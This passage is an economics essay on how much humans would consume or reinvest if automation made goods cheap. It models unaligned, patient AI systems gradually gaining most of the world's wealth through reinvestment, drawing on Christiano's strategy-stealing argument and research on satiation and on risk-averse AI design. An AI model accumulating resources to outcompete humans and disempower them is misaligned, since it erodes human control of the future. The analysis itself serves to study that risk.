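# How much people would consume and reinvest if AI made goods very cheap

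## The question and the arithmetic behind it

If machines come to do all the work that people now do for pay, wages stop mattering much, and income goes to whoever owns the machines, land and companies. Owners can spend that income on things like food, travel and medicine, or they can invest it in more machines and be richer next year. Owners who start with equal wealth but save different amounts become unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would let this inequality grow much further than it ever has. At present, the build-up of capital partly limits it. When each worker already has plenty of machines, another machine adds less and a worker's time is worth more, so returns on capital fall and wages rise. Once machines can replace workers altogether, this no longer happens, and the owners who save most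 end up with nearly everything.

The essay is about rich and poor people, but the same reasoning applies if some of the owners are AI systems. Suppose people hold most of the world's wealth and have AI assistants that do what their users want and invest as well as anybody's. Other AI systems, called patient AIs here, hold the rest. They have their own aims, which lie far in the future, so they reinvest nearly everything they earn. Nobody steals, seizes or taxes away anyone's property. People would like to live well now. How much of the future would they give up by doing so?

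How much people would consume and reinvest depends on how their wants change as they get richer and goods get cheaper. If their wants level off, consumption becomes a tiny fraction of their growing wealth. If they keep finding new things to spend on, their share of the world's wealth could shrink year after year, even without theft or war.

People dispute most of this set-up. The law does not currently let an AI own anything, though an AI might control wealth without legal title, for instance by running a company or a trust. Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to let AIs hold property and make contracts, because they think present law gives humans and AIs each a reason to disempower or destroy the other. The assumption that property will stay secure is more doubtful. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive the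 arrival of AIs far more capable than people, and expects AIs to end up with all the capital if they may own any. That could easily be right. But Mowshowitz also grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises by basic maths, and holding such premises fixed for a while is useful because it isolates one way of losing ground that would still operate if everything else went well.

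### The strategy-stealing assumption

The worry about consumption comes from a debate in AI safety about whether people could compete for influence with AIs that have different aims. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the optimistic premise that whatever an unaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its makers intended) could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence means things like money, energy and computing power, which an owner can use for any purpose later, so people need not decide today what they want the far future to look like. The name comes from game theory, where "stealing" an opponent's good strategy means showing that it was open to you too. Christiano builds on an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. If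 unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and people have 99%, the people can be treated as ninety-nine groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can do as well as the AI does, people should finish with about 99% of the influence.

Christiano then lists eleven ways this could fail. The eleventh, "Other preferences", concerns consumption. People care about things besides their influence over the distant future. Suppose the AI devotes its whole 1% to gaining influence and people devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI's 1% then competes with 9.9% instead of 99%, and the AI gets close to 10% of the influence.

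Christiano did not find this very alarming. In his view, the simplest approximation is to count only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. Unaligned AI may get a "one-time advantage" from that, but afterwards the competition continues as before, with people holding a smaller stake.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, called this "too glib" in the comments. If people would, after careful reflection, wish they had put far more weight on the long term, then spending resources on other things was a mistake, and even one such loss could forfeit much of the potential value of the universe. Dai was also unsure that the loss would happen only once. Christiano partly agreed, replying that people might well fail to understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI could give them new ways to damage it. He was particularly worried that people would hand resources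 to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai's point about size seems correct, whether or not the rest of the argument is. In the example, the AI's influence grows from 1% to about 9%. If most of what anyone could value lies in the far future, eight percentage points of influence over it is an enormous amount to give up for a more comfortable present. Whether the loss happens once or continues is a separate question, which we can work out with compound interest.

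### What consumption costs in the long run

Wealth, W, is the value of everything an owner has. The return, r, is what each unit of wealth earns in a year. Leaving out wages for now, income is the return multiplied by wealth. Consumption, C, is the part an owner uses up, so that it produces nothing later. Saving is income minus consumption, and reinvestment means putting that saving into assets that produce more income. The consumption rate, c, is consumption divided by wealth, which is different from the share of income consumed. An owner with wealth of 100 who earns 30 and consumes 3 has a consumption rate of 3% but consumes 10% of income.

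Suppose two owners start with 100 each and earn 10% a year. One consumes 3 at the end of the first year and nothing after that, while the other never consumes anything. After a year they hold 107 and 110, so the spender is 2.7% behind. A century later the spender is still 2.7% behind, because both fortunes have grown at the same rate. If the spender had waited until the end of year twenty to consume the 3, the permanent shortfall would have been only 0.45%, because 3 would have been a much smaller part of the fortune by then.

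Those two percentages are present values. The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into it if invested today: at 10%, 2.73 grows into 3 after one year, and 0.45 grows into 3 after twenty. Add up every year's consumption in the same way and the long-run loss, relative to an owner who consumes nothing, is

**loss = (present value of all consumption) ÷ (starting wealth)**

or, written out, [C₁/(1+r) + C₂/(1+r)² + C₃/(1+r)³ + …] ÷ W.

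Economics students meet nearly the same sum as the intertemporal budget constraint. Whelan (2021), in *Advanced Macroeconomics Notes*, shows that the present value of a household's consumption equals its financial assets plus the present value of its future wages. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the matching result for finite and infinite horizons. For the infinite horizon, both derivations require the present value of wealth left over in the distant future to shrink to zero. That makes sense for a household that intends to spend its money eventually. In a contest with patient AIs, however, the leftover wealth is what matters, and its present value equals starting wealth minus the present value of consumption. The textbook version also shows that if people still earn wages, whatever they consume out of those wages doesn't reduce their wealth.

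To calculate the size of the loss, suppose wealth starts at 100 and consumption at 3 a year. For simplicity, assume returns and spending run continuously through the year.

**Consumption stays at 3 forever.** Finance textbooks such as Welch's call a constant, endless stream of payments a perpetuity. Its present value is C/r, because a fund of that size earns C every year without shrinking. The loss is therefore C/(rW), which is also the share of income that the owner consumes at the outset. It is 30% at a 10% return and 10% at a 30% return. Higher returns reduce the loss because the fortune outgrows fixed consumption sooner. About 95% of the loss comes from the first ten years of spending at a 30% return, and from the first thirty years at a 10% return.

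**Consumption grows by 5% a year.** The fund F that pays for this must cover current consumption C and also grow by 5% a year itself, so rF = C + gF, where g is the growth rate of consumption. Hence F = C/(r − g). With a 30% return, the fund must be 3/0.25 = 12, and the loss is 12%. Consumption is more than eleven times as high after fifty years, yet the loss is only two percentage points larger than if consumption never rose.

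**Consumption stays at 3% of wealth.** Consumption starts at the same 3 a year but now rises with wealth. The owner's fortune grows at r − c and the non-consumer's at r, so the ratio of the first to the second falls by 3% a year. After fifty years the ratio is e^(−0.03 × 50), or 22%, which is a loss of 78% relative to the non-consumer. After a hundred years the loss is 95%, and it continues towards 100%. A booming economy doesn't reduce the loss, because r cancels out of the ratio.

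Fixed consumption and consumption that grows 5% a year both fit Christiano's description of a one-time loss, because the owner could set aside the money for either on the first day. Suppose the owner has 100 and earns a 10% return. To consume a fixed 3 a year forever, the owner puts 30 into a consumption fund and hands the other 70 to an investor who reinvests everything. The 70 then competes with the patient AIs on equal terms, provided the owner doesn't draw on it later. If the owner instead consumes 3% of wealth each year, no such split is possible, because the consumption fund would have to be the whole fortune.

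Christiano's figure of a tenth corresponds to a loss of 90%. At a 10% return, owners would lose this much if they consumed nine-tenths of their income at the start and never raised their consumption. This is large for a one-time loss, but it does not keep growing.

The same formula applies to the cases in between. The table shows the long-run loss for different growth rates of consumption, again with wealth of 100 and consumption starting at 3.

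| Yearly growth of consumption | Loss at a 10% return | Loss at a 30% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% |
| 5% | 60% | 12% |
| 7% | 100% | 13% |
| 20% | wealth runs out | 30% |
| 25% | wealth runs out | 60% |
| 27% | wealth runs out | 100% |

An owner who earns 30% a year and consumes 3% of wealth has a fortune that grows at 27%, which is also the rate of consumption growth at which the loss in the right-hand column reaches 100%. The loss therefore depends on how fast consumption grows relative to wealth. If consumption keeps pace, the loss eventually becomes total, however small the consumption rate looks in any one year. The loss stays modest if consumption grows much more slowly than wealth, but consumption that grows only slightly more slowly still takes most of the fortune.

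What this does to people's share of the world depends on where they start. Say they own 90% of all wealth and patient AIs own 10%. With consumption fixed at 3 per 100 of starting wealth, people's share settles at 86% if the return is 10%, and at 89% if it is 30%. With consumption at 3% of wealth, their share is down to 67% after fifty years and falls below half after about seventy-three. Had they started with 99%, it would have taken them roughly 153 years to fall below half. A bigger head start buys time, but not all that much, because the decline compounds. (All of this treats people as one owner with one consumption rate; in reality some would save far more than others.)

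Returns of 10% or 30%, though very high compared with what investors earn today, are more plausible if machines can build more machines without waiting for workers. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, and Trammell and Patel expect that interest rates in such an economy would probably be many times higher than 5%. The 30% figure comes up in Patel's June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas. Trammell notes there that if one robot can turn into a hundred by next year, the return measured in robots is close to 10,000%, but the price of robots may be collapsing at the same time.

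The loss formula works in any unit of measurement, as long as the same unit is used throughout. Measured in robots, the return is huge, but the price of anything robots cannot supply, such as a performance by a human dancer, also grows very fast. Spending on such things could then keep pace with wealth even if people never bought more of them. High returns might also change people's choices, since someone who expects to be vastly richer in ten years has less reason to limit their consumption today. The right-hand column alone is therefore not enough to determine how much people would consume and reinvest.

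### How patient would the AIs be?

All these losses are relative to an owner who consumes nothing, but real AI systems might consume some of their wealth. If people and patient AIs earn the same return, their relative growth depends on the consumption gap, which is the difference between their consumption rates. If people consume 3% of their wealth a year and the AIs consume 1%, people's wealth shrinks by 2% a year relative to the AIs' wealth. After fifty years, the relative loss is 63%, compared with 78% against an owner who consumes nothing.

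In the interview, Patel gives selection as a reason to expect the yardstick to be roughly right. Agents or firms that accumulate more become a larger part of the economy, so a few of them could be enough, whatever the rest are like. Trammell similarly argues that a person who never tires of having more capital will rationally save more and in the long run will have most of the wealth. Imas doubts that preferences usually work this way, since people tend to want admiration and comfort more than accumulation for its own sake. But Imas had no reply to the suggestion that a couple of exceptions might suffice, and doubts based on human psychology apply less to AIs.

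There is a little direct evidence on how current language models treat delay, but it supports few conclusions. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard psychological questionnaire that measures impatience by offering choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than those of human respondents. A discount rate, ρ, is how much less someone values a benefit for each year of delay. The models' rates are still high, because people's answers to this questionnaire are very impatient. Taken literally, the human figure makes a dollar a year away worth about 17 cents today, while the models' figures make it worth between 39 and 63 cents. Even an investor with the models' discount rates would turn down a 30% return. But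 people who give such impatient answers also pay into pensions, so the questionnaire is probably a poor guide to how anyone would manage a fortune.

The results were also inconsistent. Reasoning step by step made a smaller model more biased towards the present and a larger one more patient. In a separate test, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a small open model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years that only the six-month option could meet. The model chose the ten-year option about half the time. The best commercial models chose correctly 95% to 100% of the time, so this error seems to be a weakness of small models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) covers a wider set of models, including some that reason before answering, and finds that most of them did not respond to delays and rewards as any consistent discount rate would predict.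 None of these models was managing wealth of its own. That AIs would be patient is still an assumption, supported more by the selection argument than by measurements.

An AI that discounted the future would have its own reasons to use resources now, which would directly narrow the consumption gap. Limited wants would work somewhat differently. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the last, with total value approaching a maximum. In the paper's running example, the value of wealth w in dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). About $500 gives such an AI more than 99% of the maximum value, so it would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

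The paper addresses the worry that AIs with an income might save it and gradually take control of civilisation. It argues that AIs like these would be extremely reluctant to hold risky assets, which would make it almost impossible for them to grow their wealth. Even if they consumed next to nothing, their lower returns could keep them from getting richer relative to people. If people earned 10% on ordinary investments while such an AI earned 2% on something safe, people could consume 8% of their wealth every year and the rest would still grow at least as fast as the AI's. This depends on developers wanting AIs of this kind and managing to train them, and on no AI that is more willing to take risks owning a large amount of wealth.

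## Diminishing marginal utility and the evidence for satiation

Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit of consumption adds less benefit than the one before. A second yacht adds less to its owner's life than the first one did, and a tenth adds almost nothing. This does not guarantee that the very rich would consume only a tiny fraction of their wealth, although many people infer that it does. The inference conflates diminishing marginal utility with two stronger claims. A ceiling on utility means that the total benefit never passes a certain level, however much someone consumes. A ceiling on spending is stronger still, and means that beyond some sum the person has no wish to consume more, even for free. Of the three, only a ceiling on spending guarantees that consumption becomes a small fraction of wealth as wealth grows.

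### Three shapes of utility

Let C be a person's yearly consumption, as a multiple of what they consume today, and U their utility, or the benefit they get from it. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, U = ln C. Marginal utility is then 1/C, so someone who consumes ten times as much gets a tenth as much utility from an extra dollar of consumption. Each doubling of consumption still adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit.

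Logarithmic utility has a curvature, γ, of 1. For any other constant curvature, utility is U = C^(1−γ)/(1−γ) and marginal utility is C^(−γ). If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. For example, if γ = 2, C is measured in multiples of today's consumption, and utility is shifted to equal zero today, then U = 1 − 1/C, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Marginal utility, 1/C², becomes very small but stays above zero, so the person always wants more.

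A bliss point is a level of consumption at which marginal utility reaches zero. If it lies at ten times today's consumption, a simple formula is U = 1 − ((10 − C)/9)² for C up to 10 and U = 1 above that, where C is consumption as a multiple of today's.

| | Logarithmic | Curvature of 2 | Bliss point at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility at 10 times today's consumption | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Utility at 1,000 times | 6.9 | 0.999 | 1 |
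| Marginal utility at 1,000 times, relative to today | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 0 |
| Planned consumption after wealth rises 1,000-fold | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | at most 10 times |

The bottom row may look odd for a curvature of 2, since an extra dollar is worth a millionth of what it used to be. But someone deciding whether to consume a dollar or invest it isn't asking how much a dollar matters in absolute terms. They are comparing a dollar of consumption today with the larger sum it would buy later, and under constant curvature that comparison depends only on the ratio between later consumption and present consumption. Multiply both by a thousand and both marginal utilities fall by the same factor. The plan that was best before is still best, scaled up a thousandfold, and the consumption rate hasn't moved. (This holds the return fixed and leaves out wages.)

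So someone could already have 99.9% of all the benefit that extra consumption could ever bring and still consume the same fraction of their wealth to pursue the last 0.1%. If they were competing with patient AIs, they would eventually lose nearly their whole share of the world. That would be a terrible choice for anyone who cared about the distant future, but in these formulas people care only about their own consumption.

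### Ramsey and Keynes on having enough

The bliss point comes from the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save if it cares about future enjoyment as much as present enjoyment. Ramsey rejected unlimited utility because he thought economic causes alone could give people only a finite rate of enjoyment. He called the highest obtainable rate "bliss" and allowed that a community might reach it at some finite income or approach it forever without arriving. He therefore assumed a limit on utility but left open whether there was a limit on spending.

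Ramsey's rule for saving has a short derivation, which Ramsey credits to John Maynard Keynes. Suppose the nation saves £z this year. If it saves £1 less, it gains the marginal utility of £1 now, but its whole journey towards bliss falls behind by 1/z of a year. The cost of the delay is 1/z times the gap between bliss and present enjoyment. At the best level of saving, gain and cost are equal, so

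**saving × marginal utility = bliss − present utility.**

To illustrate, Ramsey made up a table in which a family reaches bliss, with a utility of 8, at £5,000 a year. A family with an income of £500 should then spend £200 and save £300. Spending £200 gives a utility of 3, which is 5 short of bliss, and marginal utility there is about 1/60 per pound. Dividing the shortfall by marginal utility gives £300 of saving. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

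Under the same rule, if curvature (γ) is constant and above 1, people save 1/γ of their investment income, however rich they are. With a curvature of 2, they consume half of it.

A reachable bliss point gives a very different path, which only partly helps people competing with patient AIs. Ramsey's savers accumulate in order to reach bliss. Once their income covers it, they have no reason to save, so they spend all their income and their wealth stops growing. Even though their spending is capped, their share of the world's wealth would then shrink towards zero as the AIs kept reinvesting. Satiation limits the loss only if people have more income than they want to spend and reinvest the surplus. A family that wants to spend $1 million a year and has $10 million earning 10% is exactly at bliss, with no surplus. If an AI boom raises its wealth to $100 million, still earning 10%, nine-tenths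 of its income is surplus.

At the end of the paper, Ramsey assumes that families differ in patience and that each could reach its maximum utility at a finite income. In the long run, the patient families reach this maximum, which he calls bliss, while the impatient ones live at bare subsistence.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. He allowed that relative needs might be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living, but thought absolute needs could be satisfied. He expected living standards in progressive countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, and thought people might by then prefer to devote their energies to "non-economic purposes". In his view,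 a fifteen-hour working week would be enough to keep them content.

Keynes was roughly right about growth, and incomes in the rich countries have risen several-fold since 1930. Hours have fallen much less, and a full-time job still commonly takes 35 to 40 hours a week. Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important growth in population. Both assumptions were wrong, but they hardly explain his error about hours, since incomes rose anyway. Some people had little choice about working longer, because employers rarely offer fifteen-hour jobs, and some were working to meet relative needs or to buy goods that did not exist in 1930. Still, the willingness of so many people to give up free time for more income suggests that incomes of four to eight times the 1930 level are not close to anyone's ceiling on spending, though it is weak evidence about incomes a thousand times higher.

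Keynes also expected attitudes to wealth to change. The love of money as a possession would come to look like "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", and the "purposive" man who always pushes his enjoyment into the future would lose his admirers. If that is how satiated people would feel, they might be quite poor competitors against AIs that reinvest everything. The essay's own example of compound interest gives a sense of the stakes. By Keynes's reckoning, British foreign investments earned about 6½%, of which the country brought half home to enjoy and left half abroad to grow, which happens to be what Ramsey's rule recommends for a curvature of 2. Every £1 that Francis Drake brought home in 1580 had become £100,000 by 1930. At the full 6½% it would have become about £3.7 billion. (Nobody could have found investments for that much money, but a small investor who never spent anything would have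 pulled ahead at the same rate.)

### The limit set by time

Consuming takes time, and this is a better argument for a ceiling on spending than the declining pleasure of each extra purchase. In *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (1965), Gary Becker treated the household as a small factory that combines goods with its members' time. A dinner, for example, takes up an evening as well as the money spent on ingredients. Staffan Linder applied this idea to economic growth in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970). He argued that people feel more rushed as they get richer because they have more goods to use in the same twenty-four hours.

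Yearly consumption equals waking hours multiplied by average spending per waking hour. Sixteen waking hours a day come to 5,840 a year. Someone with $10 million who consumes 3% of it each year spends $300,000, or about $51 per waking hour. If their wealth grows a thousandfold and they still consume 3%, they must spend an average of $51,000 per waking hour, including hours spent on a walk or watching a film. At a million times the original wealth, the average is $51 million an hour. If machines took over all paid work, people would have more time to consume, but this would be a one-time gain. Someone with a forty-hour job would see their free waking hours increase by only about half.

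This makes it hard to picture how most people would keep a constant consumption rate by buying ordinary machine-made goods. But people with limited time can still spend more per hour. Linder expected people who were short of time to use more goods in each hour, for instance by replacing a cheap pastime with an expensive one. Many goods also take up none of their owner's time. A large house costs the same to build however little time its owner spends there, and one person can own several.

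Sun and Tian (2023), in *Utilization burden*, generalize the argument. They define utilization burden as all the physical and mental effort that consumption demands, from studying a manual to digesting a meal, and net utility as pleasure minus that burden. The burden grows faster and faster with quantity, so at some point one more unit adds more burden than pleasure. In one of their illustrations, U = m − 0.02m²/q, where m is quantity and q is quality, meaning how easy and harmless a good is to use. Marginal utility reaches zero at m = 25q, which is 25 units at a quality of 1 and 50 units at a quality of 2. There is a satiation point at any given time, but better goods raise it. Whether it rises more slowly than wealth is an empirical question, and the model includes no data. AI assistants that did the choosing, booking, maintaining and learning for their owners would presumably raise q a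 good deal.

### Income and happiness

The best-known evidence that money stops mattering comes from surveys of happiness. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that reached 1,000 Americans a day in 2008 and 2009. For emotional well-being, respondents answered yes or no to whether they had felt happiness, enjoyment, worry or sadness during a lot of the previous day. For life evaluation, they placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible). Both measures improved with household income up to about $75,000. Above that, emotional well-being stopped improving, but the ladder score kept rising. People in the top income group (over $120,000) placed themselves 0.23 of a step higher than the group just below, a clear difference in so large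 a sample.

The $75,000 figure became famous, though it applied to only one of the two measures. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth, a happiness researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, used a finer measure. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Across more than 1.7 million answers, happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with no plateau.

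Kahneman and Killingsworth resolved their disagreement by working together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalyzed the phone data separately for happier and unhappier people within each income group. Among the least happy 15%, happiness rose with income up to $100,000. Above that, the slope was about four-fifths lower and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising at a similar pace, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000 than below. They traced the earlier plateau to the yes-or-no questions. Among people with high incomes, the positive answers averaged 89% of a perfect score, so the questions could be used to identify unhappy people but not to distinguish contented people from very happy ones.

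Even the plateau among the unhappy is doubtful. Arslan (2024) points out in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* that the three researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the older study without estimating it from the new data. When Arslan estimated the curve's shape from the data, the evidence for any flattening was weak, and any bend in the curve came above $200,000, where there are few people to measure.

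Comparisons between countries give a similar result. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) tested whether income stops mattering once a country has met its people's basic needs. In Gallup data from 155 countries, a doubling of GDP per person went with a rise in ladder scores of about 0.17 standard deviations among countries below $15,000 per person and 0.47 among those above it. The paper also found no satiation point using other cut-offs, surveys and questions. More recently, *Economic development and emotional well-being* followed 33 European countries over time and found that both everyday emotions and life satisfaction improve as a country's economy grows, though it does not claim that growth is the cause.

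These surveys include few very rich people. Killingsworth's later work tries to address this by comparing the life satisfaction of more than 33,000 working Americans with that of two groups from earlier studies, millionaires from several countries and people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports that both groups were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. On a seven-point scale, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthiest groups close to 6, and the gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was almost three times the gap between middle and low incomes. The evidence from the Forbes list is limited, however. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues report that the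 original study covered 49 people from the 1983 list, each worth over $125 million, and found them only somewhat happier than average earners living nearby. Killingsworth also cautions that the comparison doesn't show that money caused the difference; cheerful people may be better at getting rich.

If we accept these results and treat reported happiness as utility, the straight line against the logarithm of income means that utility is logarithmic and has no ceiling. The effect is small. Median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or a little over one point per doubling. If that continued, a thousandfold rise in income would add about twelve points. But under logarithmic utility the size of the effect does not change the consumption rate, because the same constant multiplies the value of consuming now and the value of consuming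 later.

These results are hard to take at face value, though, because answers on a scale that ends at 100 or at "very good" must level off eventually, whatever people feel. Stevenson and Wolfers themselves warn that calculating how fast marginal well-being falls requires assumptions about the distances between steps on such a scale. If the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy" is much larger than the step below it, the true curve bends less than the reported one.

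A bigger problem for the present question is that the surveys measure happiness, not spending. They relate happiness to income, some of which people save, and high earners may be happy partly because they feel secure having money they never touch. People can also be satisfied with very little money. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* surveyed 2,966 people at 19 sites around the world, most of them with money incomes below $1,000 a year per person. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, about where Kahneman and Deaton's Americans put themselves on their ladder. But that doesn't mean satisfied people stop buying things, and Americans above the supposed $75,000 plateau showed no sign of stopping. Happiness studies are therefore poor evidence about anyone's consumption rate, though they give good reason to doubt the popular belief that money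 stops mattering at an ordinary professional salary.

### How much money people say they want

Another approach is to ask people how much would be enough. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, surveyed 7,860 people in 42 samples across six continents. They asked people to imagine their absolutely ideal life, then choose the lottery prize they would hope to win to live it (Quartz, *How much money would you need to live your ideal life*). The prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Fewer than a quarter chose the $100 billion, and most thought $10 million or less would be enough.

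This is much closer to what we need than a happiness score, because people were asked directly about a ceiling. It also converts easily into annual consumption. A prize of $10 million provides $1 million a year forever at a 10% return, or $3 million a year at 30%. Someone who truly wanted no more than that, and whose wealth kept growing, would see their consumption rate fall towards zero.

If each of the world's roughly eight billion people had $10 million, enough to meet most people's stated wants, they would own about $80 quadrillion, or roughly 160 times all current household wealth. If wealth grew by 27% a year, it would reach that level in about twenty years, and most people's stated wants would then no longer limit how much they reinvest. But if just a fifth of people want $100 billion each, the average want is at least $20 billion, two thousand times the $10 million figure, and supplying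 it would take about another thirty years at the same growth rate. Total spending therefore depends heavily on the minority who want far more than most, so the typical answer is a poor guide to it. Some of the people who picked the top prize presumably had causes in mind rather than their own consumption.

Hardly any of the respondents can have been rich, and they were pricing an ideal life made up of things they had heard of. Someone asked the same question in 1800 would not have budgeted for air travel or antibiotics. Stated wants might also rise as people get used to having more, as the economist Richard Easterlin argued. He used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people wanted about two more than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as incomes rose.

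*Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, by Bain and Bongiorno, returns to the same surveys but uses all 11,865 respondents instead of selected groups. Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and a substantial share had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average. Reviewers objected that ten goods can't include everything people might want, and Bain complains that nobody held this against Easterlin. His complaint is fair, but the objection applies to both studies, because anyone who owned all ten goods was counted as having no unfulfilled wants, whatever else they wanted. The question about wanting a lot of money doesn't have this flaw, so it provides better evidence that many people do not feel insatiable.

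Bain also quotes an economist and journal editor who wrote that very few economists believe in literal non-satiation. If so, the dispute is mostly about how much consumption would satiate people and how quickly that amount changes.

### Food and light

Spending on single goods provides the clearest cases of satiation, and it is the only evidence here based on what people actually bought. *Tackling Keynes' question* (Chai 2017) reviews fifteen years of research on how demand for particular goods grows and slows. In a study of Russian households, calories per person levelled off at about 2,857 a day and rose almost no further with income, though some households went well beyond the average. Across the West, consumption of sugar and other sweeteners stopped growing in the twentieth century even as prices fell and incomes rose. Americans bought about three pairs of shoes each per year between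 1955 and 1970 and showed little interest in buying more.

Spending on food keeps rising with income, though more slowly than income does, because people who have enough calories start paying for quality, variety and novelty. This happens even though appetite has a firmer limit than most wants, which should make food the best case for a ceiling on spending. Spending on shoes did level off, but it rose sharply again after Americans began buying athletic and other specialised shoes in the 1970s, partly to show who they were. Chai also reports that satiation is much less common in services than in goods, which matters because services take up a growing share of spending as people get richer.

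Artificial light is the other standard example. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, notes that its real price fell 40,000-fold between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not use 40,000 times more light. At some point every room is bright enough. Imas builds this into a model of an automated economy, where the amount people want to consume approaches a finite maximum as prices fall towards zero. But Imas calls full satiation "a big assumption", since people keep finding new things to want.

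The history of lighting is less tidy than the example suggests. In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006), Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that the price of lighting in Britain fell by a factor of about 3,000 between 1800 and 2000, while use per person rose about 6,500-fold. Demand for light was finite, but far greater than a household with a few candles would have asked for. Spending on light per person roughly doubled while average income rose about fifteenfold, so light's share of income fell to about a seventh of its former level. The share could fall this far without any limit on how much light people wanted, because the price fell nearly as fast as use grew.

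Over those same two centuries, the money people saved on light went largely to other things. If demand for every good followed the same pattern as demand for light, people would consume a much smaller share of their income as they got richer. But a ceiling on each good caps total spending only if the number of goods stays fixed. With n goods and a ceiling of s on each, total spending can reach n × s, and that limit rises as people add goods.

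## How new goods keep spending from levelling off

Someone who has all the food, clothing and light they want may still have plenty left to buy, because economic growth brings new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones. If new goods arrive fast enough, people could have as much as they want of everything that exists today and still consume a constant fraction of their rapidly growing wealth.

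### A society whose only good is the horse

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society, loosely based on the medieval Golden Horde, whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists find that each additional horse adds less to people's well-being than the one before, and conclude that well-being approaches a ceiling. They are right about horses, but a middle-class American today, with modern medicine and a smartphone, seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. If a single curve related consumption to well-being in both societies, the American would have to be consuming more than an infinite amount.

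Trammell gives everyone in the horse society a million horses because a lone owner of that many would be like Genghis Khan and would enjoy outranking everyone else. A person in the middle of this society has no more rank than a middle-class American, and Trammell's intuition is that the American still has the better life. Most people would probably agree, since the American has modern goods such as dentistry.

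Economists often treat this as a problem with measuring inflation. William Nordhaus, whom Trammell quotes, proposed valuing a new product by asking how much income people would need without it to be as well off as they are with it. That works for a loaf of bread twice the usual size, since two ordinary loaves can replace it. It fails for a smartphone in the horse society if no number of horses would make up for not having a smartphone. In that case no income would be enough, so better price statistics can't solve the problem.

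Trammell instead makes utility depend on two things, total consumption C and the number of different kinds of goods N. If all goods cost the same, people spread their consumption evenly and get C/N of each. With a curvature of 2 for each good, and enough consumption to go round, the formula is

**U = N × (1 − N/C).**

Suppose the horse society has one kind of good, horses, and consumes 10 units of it. Utility is 0.9, and the society's economists estimate a ceiling of 1. If horses remained the only good, even a hundredfold rise in consumption would bring utility only to 0.999. If the number of kinds of good also rises a hundredfold, people still have 10 units of each, so utility is 90 and an extra unit of consumption is worth as much as it was at the start. The economists were badly wrong about what people would later want because they estimated the ceiling, accurately, only for the goods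 they knew.

In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) guesses that spending on today's goods has a ceiling too, and that new goods have raised such ceilings many times before. Jess Riedel objected in the comments that the goods needn't be new, because people might want none of an existing good until they have plenty of something else. This matters for forecasts because most households could go on spending for a long time on luxuries that already exist before their spending depended on new inventions.

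### Saving for things nobody has invented yet

New goods give people more to spend on, but expecting them is also a reason to save. Suppose someone expects to consume ten times as much in the future as they do now. With a curvature of 2 and no new goods, a dollar of future consumption is worth a hundredth as much to them as a dollar of consumption now. If the number of goods also rises tenfold, the two are worth the same, and the person loses much less by waiting to consume.

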